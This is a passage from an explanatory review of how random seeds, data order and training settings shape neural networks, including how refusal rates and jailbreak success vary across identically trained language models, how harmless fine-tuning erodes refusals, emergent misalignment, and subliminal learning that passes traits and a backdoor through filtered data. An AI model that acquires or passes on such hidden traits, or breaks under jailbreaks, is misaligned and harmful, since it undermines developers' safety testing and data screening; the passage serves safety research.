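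A longer learning-rate warm-up and a wider, shallower network both made training more stable. Kwok and colleagues suggest that wider, shallower networks are more stable because they are closer to the kernel regime. Even together, the two changes did not remove the sensitivity at the start of training.

Fine-tuning was much more stable than training from scratch because it starts from trained weights. But more pretraining did not always improve stability. On two language tasks, the most heavily pretrained version of BERT, a model that fills in missing words, had the highest barriers. Longer pretraining also made the language model OLMo less stable when fine-tuned on mathematics problems.

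### What stays the same across orders

Broad features of training can stay the same across random seeds. PolyPythias is a public collection of fifty pretraining runs of small language models with different seeds. Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, describe the main finding from these runs as a consistent sequence of phases. Representations change quickly at first, then most benchmark scores improve, and finally progress slows, with some small models becoming unstable.

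*Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) measured how far each training example moved a model towards its own final weights. It used PolyPythias runs in which only the data order or only the initial weights changed, along with other Pythia models. Literary text had a stronger effect early in training, and scientific and technical text had a stronger effect later. This reversal was broadly consistent across 18 model configurations. The method relies on saved checkpoints and is least accurate early in training. In a small model, the correlation between its estimates and exact values was 0.62 early in training and 0.95 late in training.

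Elgaar and Amiri tested curricula, which are deliberate orderings of the training data. They trained models with 14 million to 410 million parameters on the same 300 billion tokens, either shuffled or sorted by one of three scores: the age at which people learn the words, how common the words are, and how varied the verbs are. They also trained a model with one billion parameters on the shuffled data and on the data sorted by verb variety.

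A statistical model fitted to the smallest networks showed the same phases under every data order, though the time spent in each phase differed. In models with up to 160 million parameters, the output layer deteriorated late in training when the data was shuffled but not when it was sorted. The differences were smaller at 410 million parameters.

Averaged over model sizes, sorting the training text by verb variety raised accuracy on one type of grammatical question by about 9 percentage points, but didn't help at 410 million parameters. Sorting by word frequency lowered accuracy on another type by about 14 points. Reversing the verb ordering removed much of its overall accuracy advantage, so the direction of the ordering matters too. However, sorting by these measures also sorted the text by source, with more computer code near the start of the frequency ordering, so the experiment can't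 separate the effect of the language's difficulty from that of its subject matter.

### The representation lottery

The studies so far mostly compare models straight after training. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (November 2026), Yang and Park asked whether pretraining runs that look alike also respond alike to fine-tuning. They built an artificial world from the positions of 5,175 cities and trained models on statements about them, such as the distance between two cities, with each city identified only by a code. To predict these statements well, a model had to learn something like a map.

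Yang and Park pretrained 278 small transformers, each with six layers and a width of 128, changing only the seed for the initial weights and data order. They then fine-tuned each model on the new task of giving the angle between a line joining two cities and a line joining two others. In the fine-tuning examples, all four cities were in the Americas or all four were elsewhere. The test of generalisation mixed cities from the two groups, and answers within 10 degrees of the true angle counted as correct.

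The final pretraining losses were all within 5 per cent of each other, but accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Always giving the most common angle would score 0.10. Yang and Park counted a model as generalising only if it scored above 0.205, and 216 of the 278 models did not. Most of these had still learned the fine-tuning task, since median accuracy on new questions within a single group was 0.89 across all the runs.

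Pretraining loss was a poor predictor of which models scored highest. Fifteen models scored at least 0.30, and only two of them were among the 27 with the lowest loss. When Yang and Park instead fine-tuned 266 of the models from checkpoints with nearly identical loss, accuracy still ranged from 0.08 to 0.45. The fine-tuning seed mattered less than the pretraining seed, which accounted for 74 per cent of the variation in a random sample of 43 models, each fine-tuned with ten seeds.

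To find out which part of the seed was responsible, Yang and Park took ten runs and combined each one's initial weights with every other run's data order, which required 90 new pretraining runs. A run's original score had a correlation of only −0.12 with the average score of its initial weights under the other orders, which suggests that good initial weights were not enough. The original score's correlation with the average score of the run's data order under other initial weights was 0.02. The initial weights of the best original run averaged 0.15 with other orders. The best new combination scored 0.36, although the two runs it came from had scored 0.30 and 0.25.

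Yang and Park conclude that success depends on the combination of initial weights and data order. But if changing one initial weight can redirect training, as Kwok and colleagues' results suggest, a successful combination may be a fragile accident rather than a special match between the weights and the order. Each cell of the grid contains only one pretraining run, which isn't enough to tell these explanations apart. Repeating a successful combination with one weight slightly changed would help to separate them.

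Yang and Park argue that the winning models had formed better internal maps. When they inserted each city's true coordinates inside the network, accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.90, while shuffled coordinates left it at 0.17. They also trained two poor models to imitate a good model's internal activations before and during fine-tuning, which raised their accuracy to 0.28 and 0.27. Training the poor models to imitate the good model's outputs instead made the predictions more similar but left both models' accuracy at 0.07. Two models that agree on ordinary text may therefore generalise differently after fine-tuning.

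Another test used models pretrained on data that never related cities in the Americas to cities elsewhere. None of 30 fine-tuning runs from these models generalised to questions that mixed the two groups. Adding the missing relations after pretraining did not help in any of 25 runs, but imitating the activations of a model trained on both groups together did. In this setting, the early data limited what the model could learn from later data. This effect of order was much stronger than the small gap between two neighbouring steps.

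Yang and Park repeated part of the work with ten seeds each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. They taught the models invented facts, such as which city a person lives in and which country that city is in, and then asked for the person's country. Across seeds, accuracy on people whose country the models had not been asked for in training ranged from 0.21 to 0.32 for Pythia-160M and from 0.30 to 0.54 for Pythia-410M. Training the weakest 160M model to imitate a stronger model's activations in a late layer raised its accuracy from 0.22 to 0.40, compared with 0.26 when it was trained to stay close to its own original activations.

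The spread did not narrow with size, but ten models at two sizes are too few to show a trend, and each had only one fine-tuning run in that comparison. The city experiment's artificial setup may also exaggerate the lottery. The models were tiny, the test required a single shared map, and each score was the highest reached during fine-tuning. Yang and Park also could not identify what makes a representation good. Their best early test, which checked whether a simple linear readout could find the answer before fine-tuning, placed only 7 of the 15 best models in its top tenth.

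The city experiments show that models with similar loss can generalise differently, but not how often this happens in large language models. The experiments did not measure refusals. Arguments about deceptive models also depend on how long these chance effects of training last.

### Do networks forget their initial weights?

Training can erase some features of a network's initialization. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* by multiplying the random initial weights by factors from 0.1 to 2.5. They trained nine-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10 and averaged test accuracy over ten seeds at each scale. The table gives the difference in average accuracy between the best and worst scales with a batch size of 128.

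| Training method | Spread in test accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| SGD, learning rate 0.001 | 26.5 |
| Adam, learning rate 0.001 | 4.3 |
| AdamW, learning rate 0.001 | 4.7 |
| Muon, learning rate 0.001 | 4.0 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01, strong weight penalty | 0.3 |
| Standard recipe for SGD | 0.0 |

With the low learning rate, SGD fitted more than 99.5 per cent of the training examples at every scale, but test accuracy fell from 85.0 per cent at the smallest scale to 58.6 at the largest. Extending training from 300 to 5,000 epochs barely changed the spread in test accuracy. The standard recipe, which used a learning rate of 0.1, momentum, weight decay and altered copies of the images, gave the study's highest accuracy, 94.2 per cent.

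The two-weight network f = ab from the earlier sections helps explain this. Gradient flow never changes a² − b², so this quantity retains information about the initial weights. Finite steps with mini-batches shrink it at a rate of order η²/B per step, where η is the learning rate and B is the batch size. A weight penalty of strength λ shrinks it at a rate of order ηλ, and adaptive optimisers at a rate of order η. At a learning rate of 0.001, the mini-batch rate is so small that even thousands of epochs change a² − b² little.

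Das and colleagues found roughly the same pattern in their residual networks. When they plotted sensitivity to the initial scale against these accumulated rates instead of the number of epochs, the curves for different batch sizes nearly coincided. They present the rates as a way to organise the results, since the proofs cover only linear networks.

These results concern the scale of the initial weights, whereas a seed changes their individual values. Averaging accuracy over seeds also hides any differences between individual networks. Yang and Park trained their models with AdamW, one of the optimisers that largely erased the effect of scale, and models with different seeds still generalised very differently. A trained network can therefore depend on the individual values of its initial weights even when their scale has almost no effect.

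## How safety behaviour differs between otherwise identical runs

Developers usually test the safety of one trained model, but the results may not hold for a second model trained in the same way. Two such models can have the same average loss and refuse the same share of harmful requests, yet fail on different requests.

### Equal averages, different failures

The table gives the probability that each of two invented models complies with four harmful prompts.

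| Prompt | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Both models comply half the time on average. If refusal is always correct, they also have the same average cross-entropy loss, about 1.20, because both columns contain the same four numbers in a different order. But the correlation between the columns is zero. Suppose a developer tests only model A and adds a filter that blocks prompts 1 and 2. On the two remaining prompts, A complies 10 per cent of the time and B 50 per cent.

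Researchers observed such differences in practice before modern chatbots existed. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT on the same data to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On ordinary held-out examples, accuracy ranged only from 83.6 to 84.8 per cent. On examples that swapped subject and object, such as whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor", it ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent.

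In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues describe the general problem and identify underspecification as a key reason why models do unexpectedly badly in real use. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data of the kind they trained on. Developers often treat such models as equivalent.

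### The fine-tuning seed

Fine-tuning a safety-trained model on harmless data often makes it comply with more harmful requests. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured how much this effect varies with the seed. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two general instruction datasets, using five seeds for each combination, and recorded the share of 440 unsafe requests that each fine-tuned model fulfilled.

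Fine-tuning raised this share in every case, but by varying amounts. In the most extreme case, a Llama model after four epochs on one dataset, the share ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed.

Some of that range probably comes from the test rather than from training. The figures appear to come from answers generated at a temperature of 0.7, where the same model can answer the same prompt differently. According to a later summary of *The Instability of Safety* (2025), changing the sampling seed or temperature flips a model's decision on about a quarter of prompts. With 440 prompts, sampling noise has a standard deviation of at most about 0.02, so the results of five tests of one model would typically span no more than 0.05. The training seed therefore probably contributed to the range of 0.09, although this was the largest of about 20 such ranges.

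Llama models were more harmful on average at the higher temperature, but the ranges across seeds overlapped so much that a researcher who used only one seed might have found the opposite.

### 150 models with the same safety training

Fraser and colleagues varied the seed only in fine-tuning. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (October 2026) studied what happens when the pretraining run changes too, in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They started from DataDecide, a public collection of language models with three one-billion-parameter pretraining runs for each of 25 data recipes. A recipe is a source of text and the rules for filtering and mixing it. The three runs for each recipe differ only in the seed.

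Chang and colleagues gave every pretrained model the same supervised fine-tuning, which included examples of refusals, and the same preference tuning. They did this twice per model, with the examples in a different order each time. This produced 25 × 3 × 2 = 150 models.

Each model then responded 20 times to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, which are harmful requests worded to get past a model's safety training. An automatic classifier marked the refusals, and Chang and colleagues correlated the models' non-refusal rates across prompts.

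With only 20 answers per prompt, even the measured rates of two identical models would not correlate perfectly. Chang and colleagues corrected for this by dividing each raw correlation by √(ρ_a ρ_b), where ρ_a and ρ_b are the reliabilities of the two models' rates. They estimated each reliability by comparing one half of a model's answers with the other. If both reliabilities are 0.95, for example, a raw correlation of 0.77 becomes 0.81.

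The table gives the averages for three kinds of model pair. A reliable failure is a prompt that a model fails to refuse at least nine times in ten. The last column is one model's failure rate on the 10% of prompts that worked best on the other model, divided by the other model's failure rate on the same prompts.

| What the two models share | Correlation | Reliable failures that carry over | Relative failure rate on the worst tenth |
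|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run and data recipe | 0.984 | 75.0% | 0.994 |
| Data recipe only | 0.811 | 60.9% | 0.931 |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% | 0.919 |

A new pretraining run on the same data lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowered it by only another 0.032. The order of the three correlations was the same in all 25 recipes. By squared correlation, one model's failure rates account for about 97 per cent of the variation in another's when both come from the same pretraining run, but only about 66 per cent when they come from different runs on the same data.

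Many failures carry over between runs. The prompts that worked best on one model worked only about 7 per cent less often on a model from another run. The models agree partly because almost any model refuses the plainest requests and fails on the strongest attacks. On 1,212 prompts that combined 300 requests with 91 attack templates, Chang and colleagues subtracted the average effect of each request and each template. This widened the gap between the same-run and different-run correlations from 0.210 to 0.525. Models from different runs therefore differ most in how they respond to particular combinations of request and template.

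These differences can change which attack looks most dangerous. The same template was the most successful on both models in 67 per cent of pairs from the same pretraining run, but in only 27 per cent of pairs from different runs on the same data. Failure rates were enough to match all 75 pretraining runs correctly across the two post-training seeds. With 50 randomly chosen prompts, the matching was still correct 98 per cent of the time.

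The classifier missed many refusals, so it put the average failure rate at 0.528, which an audit lowered to 0.278. To check whether the classifier's errors had created the pattern, two of the researchers labelled 1,200 answers from four models by hand. The gap between same-run and different-run correlations was 0.156 with their labels and 0.203 with the classifier's. The gap also persisted when Chang and colleagues replaced the safety examples with other public data. All the models have at most one billion parameters, so the size of the effect in the far larger models that companies release is uncertain.

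### Repeating a run from its own seed

A seed fixes the initial weights and the data order, but not the rounding errors in a graphics processor. These processors do not always add the same numbers in the same order, which can change the last digit of the sum. To see whether this matters, Chang and colleagues pretrained one of the models twice more from its original seed. They also trained two models that combined the initial weights of one run with the data order of another.

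| What the two pretraining runs share | Correlation of failure rates |
|---|---|
| Everything (one run, different post-training seeds) | 0.985 |
| Initial weights and data order | 0.844 |
| Initial weights only | 0.822 |
| Data order only | 0.822 |
| Neither, in the comparison with the combined runs | 0.823 |
| Neither, among the original runs | 0.814 |

Repeating a run from its own seed produced models that were only slightly more alike than models with different seeds. Sharing only the initial weights or only the data order had no detectable effect on similarity, and neither did changing the hardware and software. The two reruns, which used the same setup, correlated at 0.851 with each other, while the first rerun correlated at 0.839 with the original, a difference small enough to be chance.

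In short test runs from the same seed, almost all the weight matrices differed by a few parts in a million after one step. By the end of the first full rerun, the distance between its weights and the original run's was 94 per cent of the distance between the weights of two runs with different seeds. This fits Kwok and colleagues' finding that changing one initial weight can lead an image classifier to a different solution.

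The evidence for the small benefit of sharing a seed is mixed. On harmless prompts, pairs with the same seed agreed less (0.819) than pairs with different seeds (0.851). The reruns also repeat only one original model, and the uncertainty estimates account for the choice of prompts but not the choice of model.

These results limit what any theory of training could predict. Even a theory that took the exact initial weights and data order as inputs would have to track rounding errors to predict which prompts a particular model will fail on. Without tracking them, it could predict only how failures are distributed across runs.

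Infinite-width theory predicts that differences due to the initial weights disappear as networks grow. For the one recipe that Chang and colleagues tested at several sizes, the gap between same-run and different-run correlations was 0.204 at 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at one billion. Three sizes are too few to tell whether the gap shrinks with size.

### How many runs a comparison needs

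The data recipe affects how often a model fails much more than it affects which prompts the model fails on. Chang and colleagues attribute 49 per cent of the variation in average failure rates to the recipe, 32 per cent to the pretraining run and 19 per cent to the post-training seed. These shares are rough, since the 95 per cent interval for the recipe's share runs from 12 to 70 per cent.

A single model's failure rate is an unreliable estimate of its training recipe's average. The standard error is 3.44 percentage points, about as large as the standard deviation of the averages across recipes, which is 3.5 points. When Chang and colleagues compared pairs of recipes using one model from each, 23.4 per cent of comparisons reversed the order found using all six models per recipe.

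A simple calculation gives nearly the same figure. If the recipe averages and the errors both follow normal distributions, the chance of getting the order wrong is

arctan(s/3.5)/π

where s is the standard error for each recipe. With s = 3.44, this is about 25 per cent. Using three pretraining runs per recipe reduces s to 3.44/√3, or 1.99, and the chance of a wrong order to about 16 per cent.

Showing that two particular recipes differ takes more runs. By the usual formula, an experimenter needs about 186/D² pretraining runs per recipe for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of D points at the 5 per cent significance level. That is about 8 runs per recipe for a difference of 5 points and 47 for a difference of 2.

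Additional post-training seeds are much cheaper. Each pretraining rerun took Chang and colleagues about 745 GPU-hours, compared with about 30 to post-train a model. But new post-training seeds average out only part of the noise. For b pretraining runs with p post-training seeds each, the variance of the estimated average is

σ_b²/b + σ_p²/(bp)

The 32 and 19 per cent shares imply that σ_b, the variation between pretraining runs, is about 2.7 points and that σ_p, the variation between post-training seeds, is about 2.1 points. The standard error therefore stays above about 2.7 points however many seeds an experimenter tries on one pretraining run.

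Fraser and colleagues urge researchers who study fine-tuning, where runs are easier to repeat, to report some estimate of uncertainty whenever they claim that one model or method is safer than another. They also ask reviewers to consider whether five runs of one model might be more useful than single runs of five models.

This arithmetic applies to comparisons of training methods. A developer deciding whether to release a particular model can test that model directly. But if the developer later retrains it, even with the same data and seed, the old list of successful attacks is only a partial guide to the new model's weaknesses.

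### Learning rate, batch size and optimiser

Few experiments vary the settings that theorists study and then measure safety. In 2025, Fraser and colleagues noted that researchers had generally not explored how the learning rate and optimiser affect the loss of safety in fine-tuning. Later that year, Kim, Kwak and colleagues varied the learning rate, batch size and number of epochs when fine-tuning chat models on harmless instructions (*Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*). With well-chosen settings, the share of unsafe answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat fell from 16.0 to 4.6 per cent, while its instruction-following score rose slightly.

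The improvement was smaller on harder tests. On a set of jailbreak prompts, unsafe answers fell only from 57.5 to 48.9 per cent, and the share of harmless prompts the model answered also fell, from 80.5 to 74.8 per cent. The same approach had a larger effect on Qwen2.5-3B, whose unsafe answers to direct requests fell from 63.5 to 13.3 per cent.

Kim, Kwak and colleagues attribute the effect to how far training moves the weights. Models that ended further from their starting weights gave unsafe answers more often, and adding random noise to the weights eliminated refusals before it greatly reduced general ability.

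These experiments do not show whether mini-batch noise itself weakens refusals. A lower learning rate and a larger batch both reduce the noise, but over a fixed number of epochs they also tend to reduce how far the weights move. Training the slower settings for longer only roughly compensated for this. A cleaner test would change the batch size and learning rate together, following the square-root rule for Adam, and check whether refusals stay the same.

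Evidence on the choice of optimiser is less direct. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) reports that a model forgets less during full fine-tuning if it uses the same optimiser as in pretraining. *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) compares Muon with AdamW, but it measures forgetting by the rise in loss on pretraining text. That rise could stay small even if a model stopped refusing many of the requests it used to refuse.

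No published experiment appears to vary width alone and measure refusals. Chang and colleagues compare models of different sizes, but each size has its own architecture, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of width.

### What a model learns just before fine-tuning

Data order can affect how well refusals survive later training, even when a safety test shows no difference at first. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of a partly trained one-billion-parameter model and trained each on 500 million tokens from a different source. They then gave all six the same supervised fine-tuning, including examples of refusals. Afterwards, the copies scored within about one percentage point of one another on refusals, instruction following and general ability.

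The next stage, preference tuning for helpfulness, made every copy refuse less. The refusal rate fell by 32.2 points for the copy that had last seen ordinary web text and by 24.0 points for the copy that had last seen discussions of harmful requests and safer responses. Two further copies saw the same safety and web text in opposite orders, and refusal rates fell less on all three benchmarks for the one that saw the safety text last. On one benchmark, its rate fell by 2.6 points, compared with 12.7 for the other copy.

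Lowering the learning rate in preference tuning reduced the loss of refusals in both main copies but did not remove the gap between them. The benefit shrank as the 500 million tokens became a smaller share of pretraining, from 9.1 points when they came after 49 billion tokens to about 0.5 when they came after 4 trillion. The protected model also refused more harmless requests, and the two models' answers differed at most weakly when scored by a classifier of harmful content.

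### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can also make a model behave badly on unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. In the best-known example, a model trained to write insecure code without telling the user also produces text expressing a wish to harm people. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) trained 12 open models on insecure code, using two random seeds for each, and compared them with versions trained on secure code. Two models showed the effect with both seeds, and three with only one.

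Llama-3.1-70B's alignment score fell by 0.99 points on a ten-point scale with one seed and by 2.06 with the other. Only the larger fall was statistically significant, but this does not prove that the seeds differ. Scores generally fell more in larger models, with a correlation of 0.67. But the models also differ in design and training data, so this correlation does not isolate the effect of width.

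The length of training mattered in most cases. Schreiber and Goldstein looked at earlier checkpoints and found that models had usually learned the coding task before they became misaligned. With one seed, for example, DeepSeek-V3.1 had reached 93 per cent of its final skill by step 8 of 40, with no significant fall in its alignment score. A theory that takes training time to infinity would not capture this difference. Stopping early worked less well for models trained on reckless medical advice, because they became misaligned before they had learned most of the task.

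A lower learning rate had a similar effect. Fine-tuning GPT-4o at 3 per cent of the default rate removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept 98 per cent of the task performance. However, in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules for one narrow task and found no strong runs that were better aligned at a similar or lower training loss. The two results are compatible if the loss keeps falling after task performance levels off. In that case, a gentler schedule may help mainly because the model fits the harmful data less closely.

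The training data can matter as much as the learning rate schedule. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that seemingly minor properties of the data strongly affected whether models became misaligned. A learning rate that is safe for one dataset may therefore be unsafe for another.

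## Subliminal learning and influence functions

Two results often used in AI safety describe the effect of a very small change. The first concerns subliminal learning, in which one model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output is unrelated to the trait. The second, the influence function, estimates how a trained model would differ if one example had been missing from its training data. Both are correct for small enough changes, but researchers apply them to larger ones.

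### A preference carried by numbers

Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported subliminal learning in 2025. They gave a language model, the teacher, a trait such as a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They discarded any output that contained more than numbers, then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the rest. The student also came to prefer owls.

Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with cats as the preferred animal. The student named the cat its favourite animal in 91.1 per cent of answers, compared with 2.9 per cent for a student trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher.

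Developers often train models on other models' output, a practice called distillation, and screen that output for harmful text. Subliminal learning suggests that this screening may not be enough. The effect extends beyond preferences. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that training on unrelated data raised a student model's accuracy at counting letters from 27.3 to as much as 59.8 per cent. Another student partly acquired a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger, although its training data contained neither the trigger nor the behaviour.

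### The theorem

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about subliminal learning. Suppose the teacher and the student start from the same weights, θ₀, and that learning the trait moves the teacher to θ₀ + Δ. Let J be the Jacobian of the outputs that the student will imitate, which is the matrix of their derivatives with respect to the weights. If Δ is small, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by JΔ. With a loss of half the squared difference, the student's gradient is −JᵀJΔ, so one step with learning rate η moves the student by

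ηJᵀJΔ

The inner product of this step with the teacher's change is

Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖²

This is never negative, and it is zero only if the teacher's change Δ has no first-order effect on the imitated outputs. The argument holds for any inputs, including random noise. If the teacher learned the trait in one small gradient step, Δ points along the negative gradient of the trait's loss, so the student's step lowers that loss too.

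For example, a model might have two weights, a and b, where the student imitates the output a + b and the trait depends only on b. If the teacher's b increases by 1, the imitated output also increases by 1. With η = 0.1, the student's first step raises both of its weights by 0.1. If training continues until the student's output matches the teacher's, both weights will have risen by 0.5, so the student acquires half of the trait.

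The guarantee applies to the teacher's change as a whole, not to each part of it. Suppose instead that the student imitates a − b, and that the teacher has raised a by 3 and b by 1. The student's first step then raises a by 0.2 and lowers b by 0.2. The inner product is positive (0.4), but b, the weight that carries the trait, has moved the wrong way. This can't happen if Δ is a single gradient step on the trait's loss, but a longer training run can also change the teacher in ways unrelated to the trait.

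### Sampling and filtering

The theorem assumes that the student is trained on the teacher's exact outputs, but in the number experiments it is trained only on sampled text that has passed a filter. The argument extends to this case. Let s(x) be the gradient of the log-probability that the shared starting model assigns to a text x. A small parameter change Δ multiplies the probability of that text by about 1 + s(x) · Δ.

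Now compare a training step on the teacher's filtered text with a step on text from the starting model that passed the same filter. On average, the difference between the two steps has an inner product with Δ of

η Var(s(x) · Δ)

where the variance is over the texts that pass the filter. A variance can't be negative. Removing every mention of owls therefore leaves some signal behind, unless the teacher's change affects all the remaining texts equally. The comparison with the starting model is necessary because filtering also pushes the student in directions unrelated to the trait. With few examples, sampling noise can hide the signal.

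### From one step to many

A theorem about one small step doesn't cover a whole training run. A step that is too large can raise the trait's loss even if its direction initially lowers it, because the loss surface is curved. After the first step, the student is no longer at θ₀, so its Jacobian has changed. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) describes the theorem as a local statement for this reason. In the paper's experiments on handwritten digits, students improved as the teacher moved away from the shared weights, then got worse as it moved further still.

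*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tests whether the alignment lasts. The experiment used a small network with ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to classify digits with the first ten. The student started from the same weights and learned only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. Across 100 seeds, the student still classified real digits with an average accuracy of 55.3 per cent, compared with about 10 per cent for guessing. Accuracy for individual seeds ranged from 26 to 76 per cent.

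At each step, Kitkana and Arora compared the imitation gradient with the gradient that would have taught the student to classify digits. The average cosine similarity was only 0.0075, but it was positive at 78 per cent of steps. A signal too weak to notice in one step can outweigh the noise when summed over many. If the steps were independent and their alignments normally distributed, the average alignment would be about 0.8 standard deviations above zero at each step, and the sum over the run's roughly 300 steps would be about 13 standard deviations above zero.

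*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) states a matching condition for a whole training run, under which the student acquires the trait if the summed signal exceeds the size of the summed noise. The condition is exact, but checking it requires knowing the path that training took.

Kitkana and Arora also removed the part of each imitation step that pointed towards better digit classification. Accuracy fell to 10.1 per cent, although the student matched the three extra outputs as well as before. This is strong evidence that the first-order effect causes the transfer in this small network. A milder defence, which kept the student's extra outputs close to their starting values early in training, reduced accuracy only to 49.0 per cent.

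The theorem also gives no minimum size for the effect. Zhang and Chen trained a teacher to confuse trousers with sandals in pictures of clothing, then had students imitate only its outputs on handwritten digits. A network with four hidden units picked up about 41 per cent of the teacher's confusion, but two convolutional networks picked up almost none. In fully connected networks, the share fell as width increased. Zhang and Chen attribute these differences to how much of the relevant change in the teacher's weights shows up in the outputs the student imitates.

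### Whether the models must share weights

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between independently initialised models. In later digit experiments by Li and colleagues, students reached 75.2 per cent accuracy when they shared the teacher's initial weights and 9.5 per cent when they didn't. Li and colleagues call shared initial weights a strict prerequisite for transfer, and *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) also concludes that they are required.

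*Learning Through Noise* (Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues, 2026), which also used handwritten digits, found that transfer still occurred when the student had new random hidden layers, more or fewer layers, or a convolutional network in place of a fully connected one. This worked as long as the two models had compatible output heads, the final layers that turn hidden activations into outputs. To match the teacher's extra outputs through a compatible head, the student must develop similar activations, and a compatible digit head can then classify digits from them. A new initialisation of the whole network also changes the heads, which may be why transfer failed in the earlier test.

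In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran the broadest test in language models. They fine-tuned teachers to prefer an animal, had them generate number sequences, and trained each student on 10,000 of these sequences. They then measured the probability that the student would complete phrases such as "My favorite animal is the" with the teacher's animal. They trained control students on number sequences from models without the preference.

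The second column gives the share of students whose probability was higher than that of every control. The third gives the median increase over the matched control, in percentage points, among those students only.

| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median increase among them |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M: the same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia-160M: initial weights, not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
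| Pythia-160M: data order, not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia-160M: neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo-1B: the same pretrained model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo-1B: initial weights, not corpus | 37% | 2.1 |
| OLMo-1B: corpus, not initial weights | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo-1B: neither | 37% | 2.5 |
| Different sizes (Pythia-160M and 410M) | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

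Every row is statistically significant. Under the permutation tests, chance would rarely put more than 2 to 6 per cent of students above every control. But the medians overstate the typical effect because they leave out the students that failed to beat the controls. Of the Pythia students that shared neither initial weights nor data order with their teacher, 81 per cent failed, and half of the rest gained less than one point. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that damaged the student's general language ability.

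Tang and colleagues had to retrain two of the Pythia models because they found that the public models meant to differ only in initial weights had started from the same weights. This also casts doubt on earlier comparisons that relied on those models, apparently including part of Nishida and colleagues' study of data influence.

### What the new results refute

The theorem shows that if two models start from the same weights and the teacher's change affects the imitated outputs, then one small step moves the student partly in the teacher's direction. It doesn't show that these conditions are necessary, so transfer between models with different starting weights doesn't contradict it. Such transfer does refute the separate claim that models must share starting weights for transfer to occur.

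For language models, the theorem's starting point is the pretrained model from which both teacher and student are fine-tuned. Two models that began pretraining with the same random weights but saw their data in a different order have different weights when fine-tuning starts, so only the two "same pretrained model" rows of the table meet the theorem's condition. Those rows also show by far the strongest transfer, which suggests that the theorem's conclusion often holds despite many training steps, sampling and filtering.

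The neural tangent kernel helps explain why transfer can happen without shared weights. Suppose the teacher learns its trait from one small step on a single prompt. This shifts its outputs on a set of unrelated inputs in proportion to k_T, the list of its kernel values between the prompt and those inputs. Let k_S be the same list for the student. With squared error, learning from the shifted outputs changes the student's own answer to the prompt in proportion to

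k_S · k_T

When the models share weights, the two lists are the same, so the product is a sum of squares. Li and colleagues derive a similar product for this case. When the weights differ, the product is still positive if the two models relate the prompt to the unrelated inputs in similar ways. Models trained on similar text might well do so, but nobody appears to have measured these lists for the pairs in the table.

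This account is incomplete. The product stays the same when the two models swap roles, but Tang and colleagues found that swapping could greatly change the amount of transfer. For example, when students learned from the teacher's full probabilities instead of sampled numbers, Pythia-160M passed a preference to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion parameters but acquired little from any of them.

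The abilities to pass on a preference and to acquire one also developed at different times during pretraining. The product of a teacher factor and a student factor, corrected for how close the checkpoints were, explained at least 90 per cent of the variation in transfer between held-out pairs of checkpoints from the same Pythia run. A developer who finds little transfer from a model to a copy of itself therefore can't assume that the model is harmless as a teacher for other models.

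### What carries the signal

Tang and colleagues also tested how much of the signal lies in the order of the numbers. They replaced each number in the training data with one drawn at random, based only on how often the teacher used each number at the start of its sequences. In Pythia models, these scrambled sequences kept 40 to 92 per cent of the transfer. In OLMo models, they kept only 5 to 36 per cent. Earlier work on larger chat models also found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect. A defence that shuffles data may therefore work for one model family and fail for another.

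In the experiments with full probabilities, the student wrote its own text and learned from the teacher's probability for every possible next token. Preferences transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. This kind of training is increasingly common. However, the data is more related to the preferences than it looks, because the teacher's probabilities include those for animal names even when no animal appears in the text. When Tang and colleagues limited training to the teacher's ten most likely tokens and excluded animal names, transfer fell sharply. Some remained when teacher and student came from the same model, but there was almost none from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M.

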